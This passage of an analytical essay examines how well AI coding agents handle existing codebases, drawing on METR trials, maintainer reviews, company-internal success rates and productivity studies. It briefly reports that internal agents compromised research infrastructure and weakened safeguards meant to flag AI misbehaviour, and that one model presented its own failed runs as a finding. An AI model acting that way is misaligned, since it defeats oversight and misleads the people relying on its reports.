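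Comparisons using these tasks are less controlled than the FeatureBench experiment. Scoring a philosophical argument differs from fixing a program in subject and skills as well as in feedback, and the results depend on the judges' standards. The comparisons give some evidence of how much it matters whether a program can check the result and, for evaluation design, how fully a request can state what the client wants.

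### Where the comparisons disagree

The evidence is mixed on whether existing code helps agents. FeatureBench suggests that an existing repository helps strong models, while Shayanfar and colleagues found that agents failed more often when a change affected code with many connections to the rest of the program. Both findings could be right if agents benefit from reading existing code but struggle to change it. Testing this would require giving agents the same change to make in two versions of a program, one in which the affected code has few connections to the rest and one in which much of the program depends on it.

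The comparisons also differ on whether larger tasks are harder. In FeatureBench, Claude Opus 4.5 passed fewer tests as the amount of missing code grew. On PACE-Bench, the number of changed lines barely correlated with scores, and unstated requirements seemed to matter more. FeatureBench's prompts average 4,818 words and specify the functions in detail, so the amount of work may be one of the few remaining sources of difficulty. A short change can be as hard as a long one when much of the request is unstated.

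It is less clear why METR found a penalty for messiness when the later LessWrong search for individual features found almost nothing. One possible reason is that METR added 16 features together, so several small effects could have produced a visible one. The LessWrong analysis mostly tested features separately and applied a strict correction for testing so many. It also used models released about a year or more after most of those in METR's analysis, so the penalty may have shrunk, and it rated different features, so it may have missed the cause.

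None of these comparisons isolates organizational constraints. The messiness analysis comes closest, because a changing environment is one of the task features it considers, but METR's original tasks had almost no organizational constraints. Researchers would need a different experiment to learn how an agent handles a tax rule that can't go live while the accountants are closing the month.

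## Studies with open-source maintainers

Researchers can study one organizational constraint, code review, directly because open-source maintainers will judge patches for pay. METR has twice compared test results with a full review of agents' patches, and the patches did far worse under review both times. The tests and reviews covered changes to the same mature codebases, so the age of the code alone can't explain the gap. METR also timed experienced developers working on their own projects with and without AI. AI slowed them down in early 2025. Newer models probably speed them up, but METR no longer considers its trial a reliable measure of how much.

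### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes) to it. The projects averaged about ten years old and 1.1 million lines of code. METR's time-horizon measurements leave out high-context workers like these, whose projects are close in age to the wholesaler's system.

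Each developer listed tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features of up to two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time.

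The developers reported how long they worked on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. Their times therefore include the work needed to meet the project's standards, whereas a benchmark usually treats a task as finished when the tests pass.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. It increased that time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

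Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random variation. A 19% slowdown corresponds to $\beta = \ln 1.19 \approx 0.17$. The forecast adjusts for task difficulty. By chance, the tasks where developers could use AI were somewhat harder, and a plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

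### Why AI slowed the developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: developers expected too much from AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the code.

In the trial, AI slowed developers down more on kinds of task they already knew well. One developer was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone records a change) for the first time, and thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another wrote that in a specialized part of the code, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

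Several developers described gaps in the model's knowledge of the kind that would cause trouble in the wholesaler's system. In one case, the model lacked the information that a line had to stay to meet an odd backward-compatibility requirement. The developer found this sort of thing very hard to explain to the model.

Unreliable output also took up developers' time. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. In a sample of screen recordings from tasks where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

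The evidence that large, old codebases contributed to the slowdown is weaker. It consists of developers' comments and a comparison with earlier experiments, in which AI sped people up on tasks closer to greenfield work. In one, developers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster. But the earlier experiments also used different people, models and tasks. Becker and colleagues correctly say that their results are consistent with large speedups on small greenfield projects, but their trial had no greenfield group to test this.

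Whether AI slows someone down also depends on how fast they work without it. Outside contractors were far slower than maintainers on METR's own repository, so the same AI output might have saved a contractor a good deal of time while slowing a maintainer down. The trial is therefore better evidence about the value of AI to experienced maintainers than about what an agent can do in old code.

### Objections to the trial

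Inexperience with the tools could explain the result, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience in it was faster with AI. After publication, however, a second developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours of experience to Becker and colleagues. Including both developers changes the estimate for experienced users from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. This removes most of the trial's best evidence for a learning effect, though two people are too few to show how much practice helps.

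Developers probably were not slower with AI because they did more on each task. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they had AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. But those who said that AI had expanded their tasks saw a smaller slowdown than the others, when extra work should have made it larger. Inaccurate timekeeping is also unlikely to be the cause, since screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from self-reported times on the same tasks.

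The choice of tasks and participants matters more for how far the result applies. Developers split large jobs into pieces of two hours or less, so the tasks were smaller than their usual work and possibly better defined. People who relied heavily on AI may also have been less willing to join a trial where they couldn't use it for half their tasks.

The 19% slowdown also reflects early-2025 tools and shouldn't serve as an estimate for current ones. A participant who works on the forum LessWrong's code wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown was plausible for the start of the trial, but much harder to believe only a few months later.

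### The follow-up trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group. The results, which METR (2026) reported in February, cover 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

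The new recruits' repositories included smaller, less mature and "more greenfield" ones, but the recruits' estimated gain from AI was smaller than the returning developers'. This is very weak evidence against the idea that AI helps most on greenfield projects, because the published intervals imply that the difference between the groups is about one standard error, and the groups also differed in other ways.

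More fundamentally, METR considers the estimates unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tasks without AI.

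Even a few missing tasks could make a big difference. Suppose that AI saves a developer 5% on nine tasks out of ten and 90% on the tenth. Averaging logarithms, as the first trial's regression did, gives an overall saving of

$$1 - 0.95^{0.9} \times 0.10^{0.1} \approx 0.24.$$

If the developer withholds the tenth task, the estimate falls from 24% to 5%.

A reanalysis of the data gives some support to this explanation. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, and they tended to withhold those tasks. But a 12% speedup is far smaller than cutting a task from 20 hours to two, so the data can't show how large the gains were on the withheld tasks.

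Agents also made task times harder to measure, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work depended on whether they could use AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use it, and one developer completed none of those tasks.

METR thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. That reading seems fair, and it is slightly more cautious than the one in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration".

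Surveys avoid the withholding problem but depend on people's judgment of their own speed, which was wrong by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three measures. METR doubts the size of these gains, and its own staff, who know the earlier result best, reported the smallest increases in value. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent those with strong views.

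A newer study design gives everyone the same task, so participants can't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models rather than AI with no AI, and the participants weren't maintaining their own projects. It is still unclear how much current AI helps maintainers in codebases they know well.

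### Passing tests and being ready to merge

In the first trial, developers with access to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slower, even though that model had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's suite and many of the trial's tasks took people about that long. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, tested whether automatic scoring could explain part of the mismatch between the benchmark and trial results.

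An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library with 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool with 100,000. The original maintainers had taken 1.3 hours per issue on average. METR ran the maintainers' tests, which the agent hadn't seen, on the agent's code. It then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues to judge whether the project could merge the patch without substantial extra work. It excluded runs in which the agent had found the maintainer's solution online.

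The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, with a margin of error of 19 points either way. Not one of the 15 reviewed patches was ready to merge:

| Problem found in review | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
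| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every patch had at least three of these problems. Problems other than those with the main function were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed, which suggests that test scores are a poor guide to them. Only four patches passed, though, which is a very small sample. If half of all such patches were good enough to merge, METR would still have had a 6% chance of seeing all four rejected.

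Review differs from testing because the reviewer considers what will happen to the code later. An agent could add the wholesaler's new tax by writing 7% into each of the four calculations. The invoices would all be correct and the tests would pass. A reviewer would probably ask for the rate to be stored in one place, since otherwise someone will eventually update only three of the four. Reviewers can also notice edits unrelated to the request, missing explanations for the next developer, or cases nobody thought to test.

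METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches ready to merge, or 42 minutes per patch across all 15. The maintainers originally took 1.3 hours, so the patches might save time even when they fail review. The estimates are rough, though, and METR's staff made them with the maintainers' finished solutions in front of them. A developer without a finished solution also has to find out what is wrong with the patch, which could use up much of the saving. That would fit the slowdown in the trial.

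### Existing code and stricter scoring

The same experiment gives a rough estimate of the penalty for existing code alone. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, a model with a one-hour horizon has a 44% chance of completing a 1.3-hour task. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, and the difference is well within the margin of error. METR concludes that, when scored by tests, these issues were no harder for the agent than HCAST tasks of about an hour.

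The human times aren't quite comparable, because the HCAST times come from people new to the task and the times here come from maintainers. If a newcomer needed an extra 90 minutes to learn the code, the average issue would take 2.8 hours and the curve would predict a 29% success rate. The agent's 38% is consistent with that prediction too. With either set of times, the result shows no clear penalty for working in a mature repository, though a moderate penalty could easily go undetected in a sample of 18 tasks.

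These were also favourable examples of brownfield work. METR chose issues with good tests and checked that solving them required no private knowledge. One issue was a request for a new function to cut up text containing emoji. The request included the function's name and arguments and a link to a related function in the same library. The agent had to follow the library's conventions but, unlike someone adding the tax rule, didn't have to change behaviour that other code relied on.

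The project's conventions result partly from its age and size. A large library with hundreds of contributors needs strict rules about documentation and formatting, and METR notes that many other projects don't. Stricter scoring and existing code therefore often occur together, though they are separate in principle. To fully separate their effects, researchers would also have to have greenfield programs reviewed. Agents might lose many points there too, since on ProgramBench they tend to put everything in one large file.

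### Would maintainers merge the patches?

METR's staff did the reviewing in August, but in METR's larger study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The maintainers came from three projects in SWE-bench Verified: the machine learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

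The main analysis uses patches that passed the benchmark's tests and counts patches that failed as rejections. This seems reasonable, because maintainers who looked at 31 failing patches covering 27 issues found a valid fix for only one issue.

Reviewers weren't told which patches came from AI. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejected patches were nearly acceptable. Maintainers don't always agree about the final details.

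METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of all tasks, its adjusted score is

$$\frac{0.34}{0.68} = 50\%.$$

After the adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

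The adjustment makes the comparison fairer but not exact. The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 human patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include that uncertainty. Reviewers might also have recognized some of the human patches from their own projects, which would have raised the measured rate.

The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest are all established projects, so this variation can't come simply from whether a task involves existing code. It may reflect differences in project standards, or in the habits of individual reviewers, since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each.

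Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests: the code was poor (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions), the patch fixed the issue but broke something else, or it didn't really fix the issue. The last two reasons show that the tests had missed functional errors as well as untidy code. METR made the study more lenient by telling reviewers not to reject a patch for lacking new tests, a problem it had found in every passing patch in August.

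The two studies' rejection rates aren't directly comparable. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the August study, compared with about 17 in the March study, and a larger change has more places for errors.

### Progress across model generations

It is much less certain whether the gap between tests and review is growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only models that were the best available at release. For scikit-learn alone, adjusted acceptance rose faster than test scores.

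The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses these data to argue that models' programming ability had not improved for more than a year. A reply points out that the sample mixes different lines of models, so the apparent lack of improvement may partly reflect which models METR tested.

The reasons for rejection also show that models were getting closer to mergeable work, which the acceptance rate alone can miss. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many rejections shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the study is weak evidence of the acceptance rate for current models.

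METR also converted both kinds of score into 50% time horizons, using the benchmark's own estimates of how long each task takes an engineer:

| Model | Horizon scored by tests | Horizon scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

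For Sonnet 4.5, the test-based horizon is six to seven times the one based on review. Individual figures are uncertain because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extend the curves beyond the data. METR is confident only that tests substantially overstate the horizon. METR's interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 to 2 months, which is too wide to support any claim about the growth rate.

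### A second attempt

The agents in both review studies had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality and convention problems. In the August sample, a reminder to write documentation might have been enough to fix some problems. But each patch had at least three problems, and a reminder wouldn't help an agent that had misunderstood the issue.

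Records from real projects suggest that agents can do much of the repair work. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 agent-written changes that popular open-source projects had merged, along with 5,044 human ones from the same repositories and period. The agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote 69.6% of the fixes to agents' changes.

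Barnett's comparison is not randomized, so the agents may have had different kinds of work. It also shows that some problems get past reviewers, so a merge decision is an imperfect standard, though stricter than a test.

Feedback also takes reviewers' time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that review took longer and more changes needed revision after companies adopted coding agents. If an agent needs three rounds of comments on the tax rule, it may have been quicker for the wholesaler's remaining expert to write the ten lines alone. METR suggests measuring this more directly by comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch.

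## Results on companies' own work

AI companies use agents every day on their own private codebases, so their records cover work that nobody designed as a test. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that its researchers gave them. Success varied greatly between kinds of work, although most of the work presumably involved existing systems. Productivity records elsewhere show large increases in the amount of code written but smaller increases in finished software. Review, permissions and coordination probably account for part of this difference.

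### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes how OpenAI measures coding agents' success on tasks that members of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure, gave them in the course of their work. An agentic AI classifier looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

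Leaving out unclear outcomes can substantially distort the success rate. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 30 are unclear. The reported success rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Tasks that only a person can judge are probably more common among the unclear ones, so this measure may share some of the bias of automatic scoring.

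OpenAI updated its method for the November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The new figures count tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

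Agents' success rates are much lower when tasks with human intervention don't count. In September, OpenAI reported that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. If that is still true, agents complete more than twice as many of these tasks when people can intervene as they do alone.

The two rows are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon on this work. Take the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.83 and 5.66 hours, as the length of its tasks. The log-odds of success in October were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones. Since the midpoints are one doubling apart, the slope $b$ of METR's curve is the difference between them:

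$$b \approx 0.62 - 0.16 = 0.46, \qquad \log_2 \frac{h}{2.83} \approx \frac{-0.16}{0.46} \approx -0.35, \qquad h \approx 2.2 \text{ hours}.$$

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. The 50% horizon on OpenAI's delegated work grew about 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter.

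The 80% figures are much less reliable because they extend a curve through two points to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. Still, Naam's figures imply a similarly short 80% horizon of about 12 minutes, since Naam puts an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure.

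A flat curve could mean that many tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If more than a fifth of the tasks need access or a decision that only a person can provide, no agent can reach 80% success alone, however short the tasks are. Organizational constraints could easily have this effect, and so could impossible tasks, which Naam lists among the objections to this kind of comparison.

Unlike METR's times, OpenAI's estimates may also be for people who already know the code. Adding the 90 minutes of learning assumed earlier would make a three-hour task four and a half hours long by METR's measure, which would lengthen the horizon somewhat.

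### What researchers choose to hand over

The rise from 23% to 46% doesn't come entirely from better models if researchers also changed what they delegated. OpenAI cautions that they may have done so, and the effect could be large. Agents succeed on an estimated 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code to serve models. If these were the only two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to half, the average would rise from

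$$0.25 \times 79\% + 0.75 \times 25\% = 38.5\% \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.5 \times 79\% + 0.5 \times 25\% = 52\%,$$

with no improvement in the agents at all.

Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks over time, in which case the figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by estimated time removes the effect of length, but newer tasks can still require more judgment than older ones of the same length.

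Researchers' choices about which tasks to delegate affect the agents' success rate as well as its trend. Researchers may not delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make its success rate higher than on their work as a whole. But an attempt takes little of a researcher's time, so some may delegate tasks with poor odds. Researchers now use agents more freely. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, though EconoTimes notes that a shift to more expensive models could explain part of the increase. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. None of these usage figures measures the quality of the work.

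### Watching systems and changing them

Task length probably doesn't explain all of the 54-percentage-point gap between monitoring and serving code. To explain the whole gap, serving tasks would have to take people about 16 times as long as monitoring tasks on METR's curve with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, or about 39 times as long with the flatter slope from OpenAI's October figures.

The age of the code probably doesn't explain the gap either, because both kinds of work involve existing systems. An agent can monitor a training run by reading its output and reporting problems, without changing the system. Serving code, however, has to fit into the software that runs finished models and delivers their answers, and presumably has to meet speed and reliability requirements that a quick test might not reveal. This fits the earlier suggestion that agents benefit from reading existing code but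 struggle to change it.

Monitoring may also be easier because a default answer is often right. If three quarters of training runs have no problem, an agent that always reports no problem will be correct 75% of the time. The 79% figure would be much more informative alongside the share of real problems that agents caught.

OpenAI's account of its internal technical support offers better evidence that agents can cope with unfamiliar existing systems. Colleagues reported that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that grew to offset the decline.

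Debugging experiments on a company's private systems is brownfield work, and agents seem to do it well. A broken experiment usually produces an error message, and the agent can rerun the experiment to check a fix. The evidence is indirect, though, because researchers may stop asking colleagues for help when an agent is more convenient, even if its answers are worse.

Agents contribute less to deciding what to work on. When OpenAI sorted agents' output by type of research activity, every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share of the output. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticized agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the ideas sampled from work on GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.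 The gap in judgment between agents and people may therefore be closing, although a few examples can't show how fast.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's internal figures point to a similar level of reliability. Naam takes them from the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and finds that the same 26.7-hour extrapolation is 177 times Google's 80% horizon, which puts that horizon at about nine minutes. The difference from OpenAI's 12 minutes is too small to mean much because the companies' tasks and ways of judging success differ.

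In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google also assessed AI's effect on its research and found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end. Some components of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. These findings are compatible with agents that do many individual tasks well, because speeding up one stage has little effect on the whole if researchers then have to wait for another.

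Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% have different denominators, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Claude is less capable. If researchers delegated half of their work and agents completed 46% of that half, agents would have completed only 23% of the total. Anthropic's measure comes closer to showing how much of a job AI can do, because it includes the work that people keep for themselves. But it also counts supervised work, so it doesn't measure how often AI succeeds unaided.

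Outsiders can't check most of these figures because the tasks are confidential, as are the code and conversations that would show whether the classifier judged a task correctly. In November, METR assessed AI's effect on research at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. Naam calls those redactions irresponsible and credits OpenAI with setting the standard for disclosure. However, OpenAI sells coding agents and chose the measures and the method.

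AI companies are also unusually favourable places for agents, because their staff can document what only they knew, add tests, or reorganize code so that agents can work on it. Alibaba's engineers raised their agent's PACE-Bench score by changing only the scaffold. Such changes benefit the company that makes them, but an improvement that depends on them is little evidence of how agents would perform at the wholesaler, where nobody still there fully understands the rounding code.

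### Epoch AI's employee standard

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, much of which has little to do with old code. The tests grew out of researcher Anson Ho's attempt to automate his own job, in which AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the larger set of tasks that followed, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Models must gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch scores the work against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means it would be content to automate the task.

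In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues point out that models may meet the easier rubric items first, so a model that scores 65% could have handled much less than 65% of the difficulty. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

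While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A simple automatic check could easily have passed the experiment because it ran and produced results. To catch the mistake, a researcher would have had to notice that the result made no sense.

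Fable 5.1 made a different kind of error when designing a graphic in Epoch's style. It had many examples to learn from but put too much information in its chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

Newer models didn't change the overall result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores.

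However, Epoch's choice of tasks makes a complete failure more likely. By October it had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task that models master, models will keep failing the rest even as they take over more of the job. The scores cover only the remaining tasks, so the list of removed tasks is at least as useful for tracking automation.

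These results are evidence of a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, but not of a brownfield penalty, because a new chart and a new experiment both leave the agent considerable freedom to choose its approach. As with the wholesaler's tax rule, success on these tasks depends on standards and background knowledge that are only partly in the request.

### Gains by type of codebase

Companies can benefit from agents that rarely finish a job alone, so productivity records measure something different from success rates. The productivity data most relevant to greenfield bias come from a group at Stanford. Yegor Denisov-Blanch, a researcher there, presented them in a 2025 talk, *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity?* The group used software that reads the code changes in companies' private repositories and estimates how much useful work each contains. They trained the software to reproduce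 the judgments of a panel of experienced engineers, so that developers would not get credit merely for writing more lines.

Productivity gains from AI depended on both the starting point and the complexity of the work:

| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | 30% to 40% | 10% to 15% |
| Brownfield | 15% to 20% | 0% to 10% |

AI helped more with greenfield work at each level of complexity, which supports the common belief that it helps less with old code. But complexity mattered at least as much, since developers gained more from AI on simple brownfield tasks than on complex greenfield ones. Someone who knew only whether a project was new could therefore badly misjudge the benefit.

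The study was also observational, so its results may partly reflect differences in experience, tools and enthusiasm for AI between teams that build new products and teams that maintain old ones. A model trained on engineers' ratings of code can't measure whether customers wanted the feature. The figures are for the AI tools of 2025, the year METR's randomized trial found that AI slowed experienced maintainers down. Gains are probably larger now in all four groups.

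### More code than finished software

Two 2026 studies measured output after agents had become more capable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reverted (undid) didn't rise.

This is good evidence that developers with AI can change existing software much faster without an obvious collapse in quality. It is less clear that they did twice as much useful work, since a developer told to double output can split one change into two pull requests. The revert rate can also miss clumsy changes that a team keeps and repairs later, which Barnett found open-source projects doing more often with agents' changes than with human ones. If the share of reverted changes stays the same while the total doubles, the team has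 twice as many bad changes to find and undo.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Part of this gap may be because activity is a poor measure of progress. Developers may also have used AI to put more into each release, or to start projects they never finished.

A simple bottleneck could produce the same numbers. Suppose that writing code takes a fraction $s$ of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), and that everything else takes as long as before. Releases then become 1.3 times as frequent if

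$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/2.8} = 1.3, \qquad \text{which gives} \quad s \approx 0.36.$$

If coding were only about a third of the work, which is quite plausible, releases would become just 56% more frequent even if AI wrote code instantly. This calculation uses the highest reported increase in activity, so it is an illustration and not an estimate of how developers spend their time. Still, it shows that a very capable coding agent could have a modest effect on finished software even if it had no weakness in working with old code.

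### Review, permissions and coordination

Organizational constraints are one reason AI doesn't speed up some work. They differ from the difficulty of old code because an agent can understand the code perfectly and still be unable to finish. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it, a decision the company had reserved for a person.

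Whether such a case counts as a success depends on the purpose of the measurement. Someone studying Claude's technical ability would say it does. It might count as a failure on a strict measure of work completed without human intervention, though a new employee would probably have had to ask too. A company that wants to know how many engineers it needs should care mainly about how long the decision takes.

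Permissions can also change what an organization gets done, even when nobody's abilities have changed. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. On August 7, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%.

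Teams partly worked around the August restrictions by assigning 17.2% more processors to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These figures describe experiments on models, not tasks that agents completed, so they can't show how much permissions lower an agent's success rate. But they are unusually direct evidence that a rule can redirect or delay work within days, an effect that a benchmark with fixed permissions would not have recorded.

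Agents sometimes break the rules instead of waiting. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. An automatic test of the code they had been asked to write might not have detected this. For the company, an agent that finishes a job by weakening its monitoring has failed. The usual response is to restrict what agents may do without approval, which makes unaided success even rarer.

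Review has a similar effect. If developers submit twice as many pull requests, reviewers need twice the time, even without the longer reviews that Chen and Stratton found. Agents can help review, but somebody still has to decide whether to trust them, and that decision may depend more on who is responsible for a mistake than on how often mistakes happen.

Coordination is the constraint with the least direct evidence. The wholesaler can't release its tax rule until the accountants have closed the month, even if an agent writes the ten lines in two minutes instead of two hours. Adding this requirement to the agent's instructions would supply the missing information and stop it from releasing the change at the wrong time. The wholesaler could also let the agent release changes by itself once the month has closed, but someone at the company would have to give up that decision.

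## How a skewed task mix changes a task-length forecast

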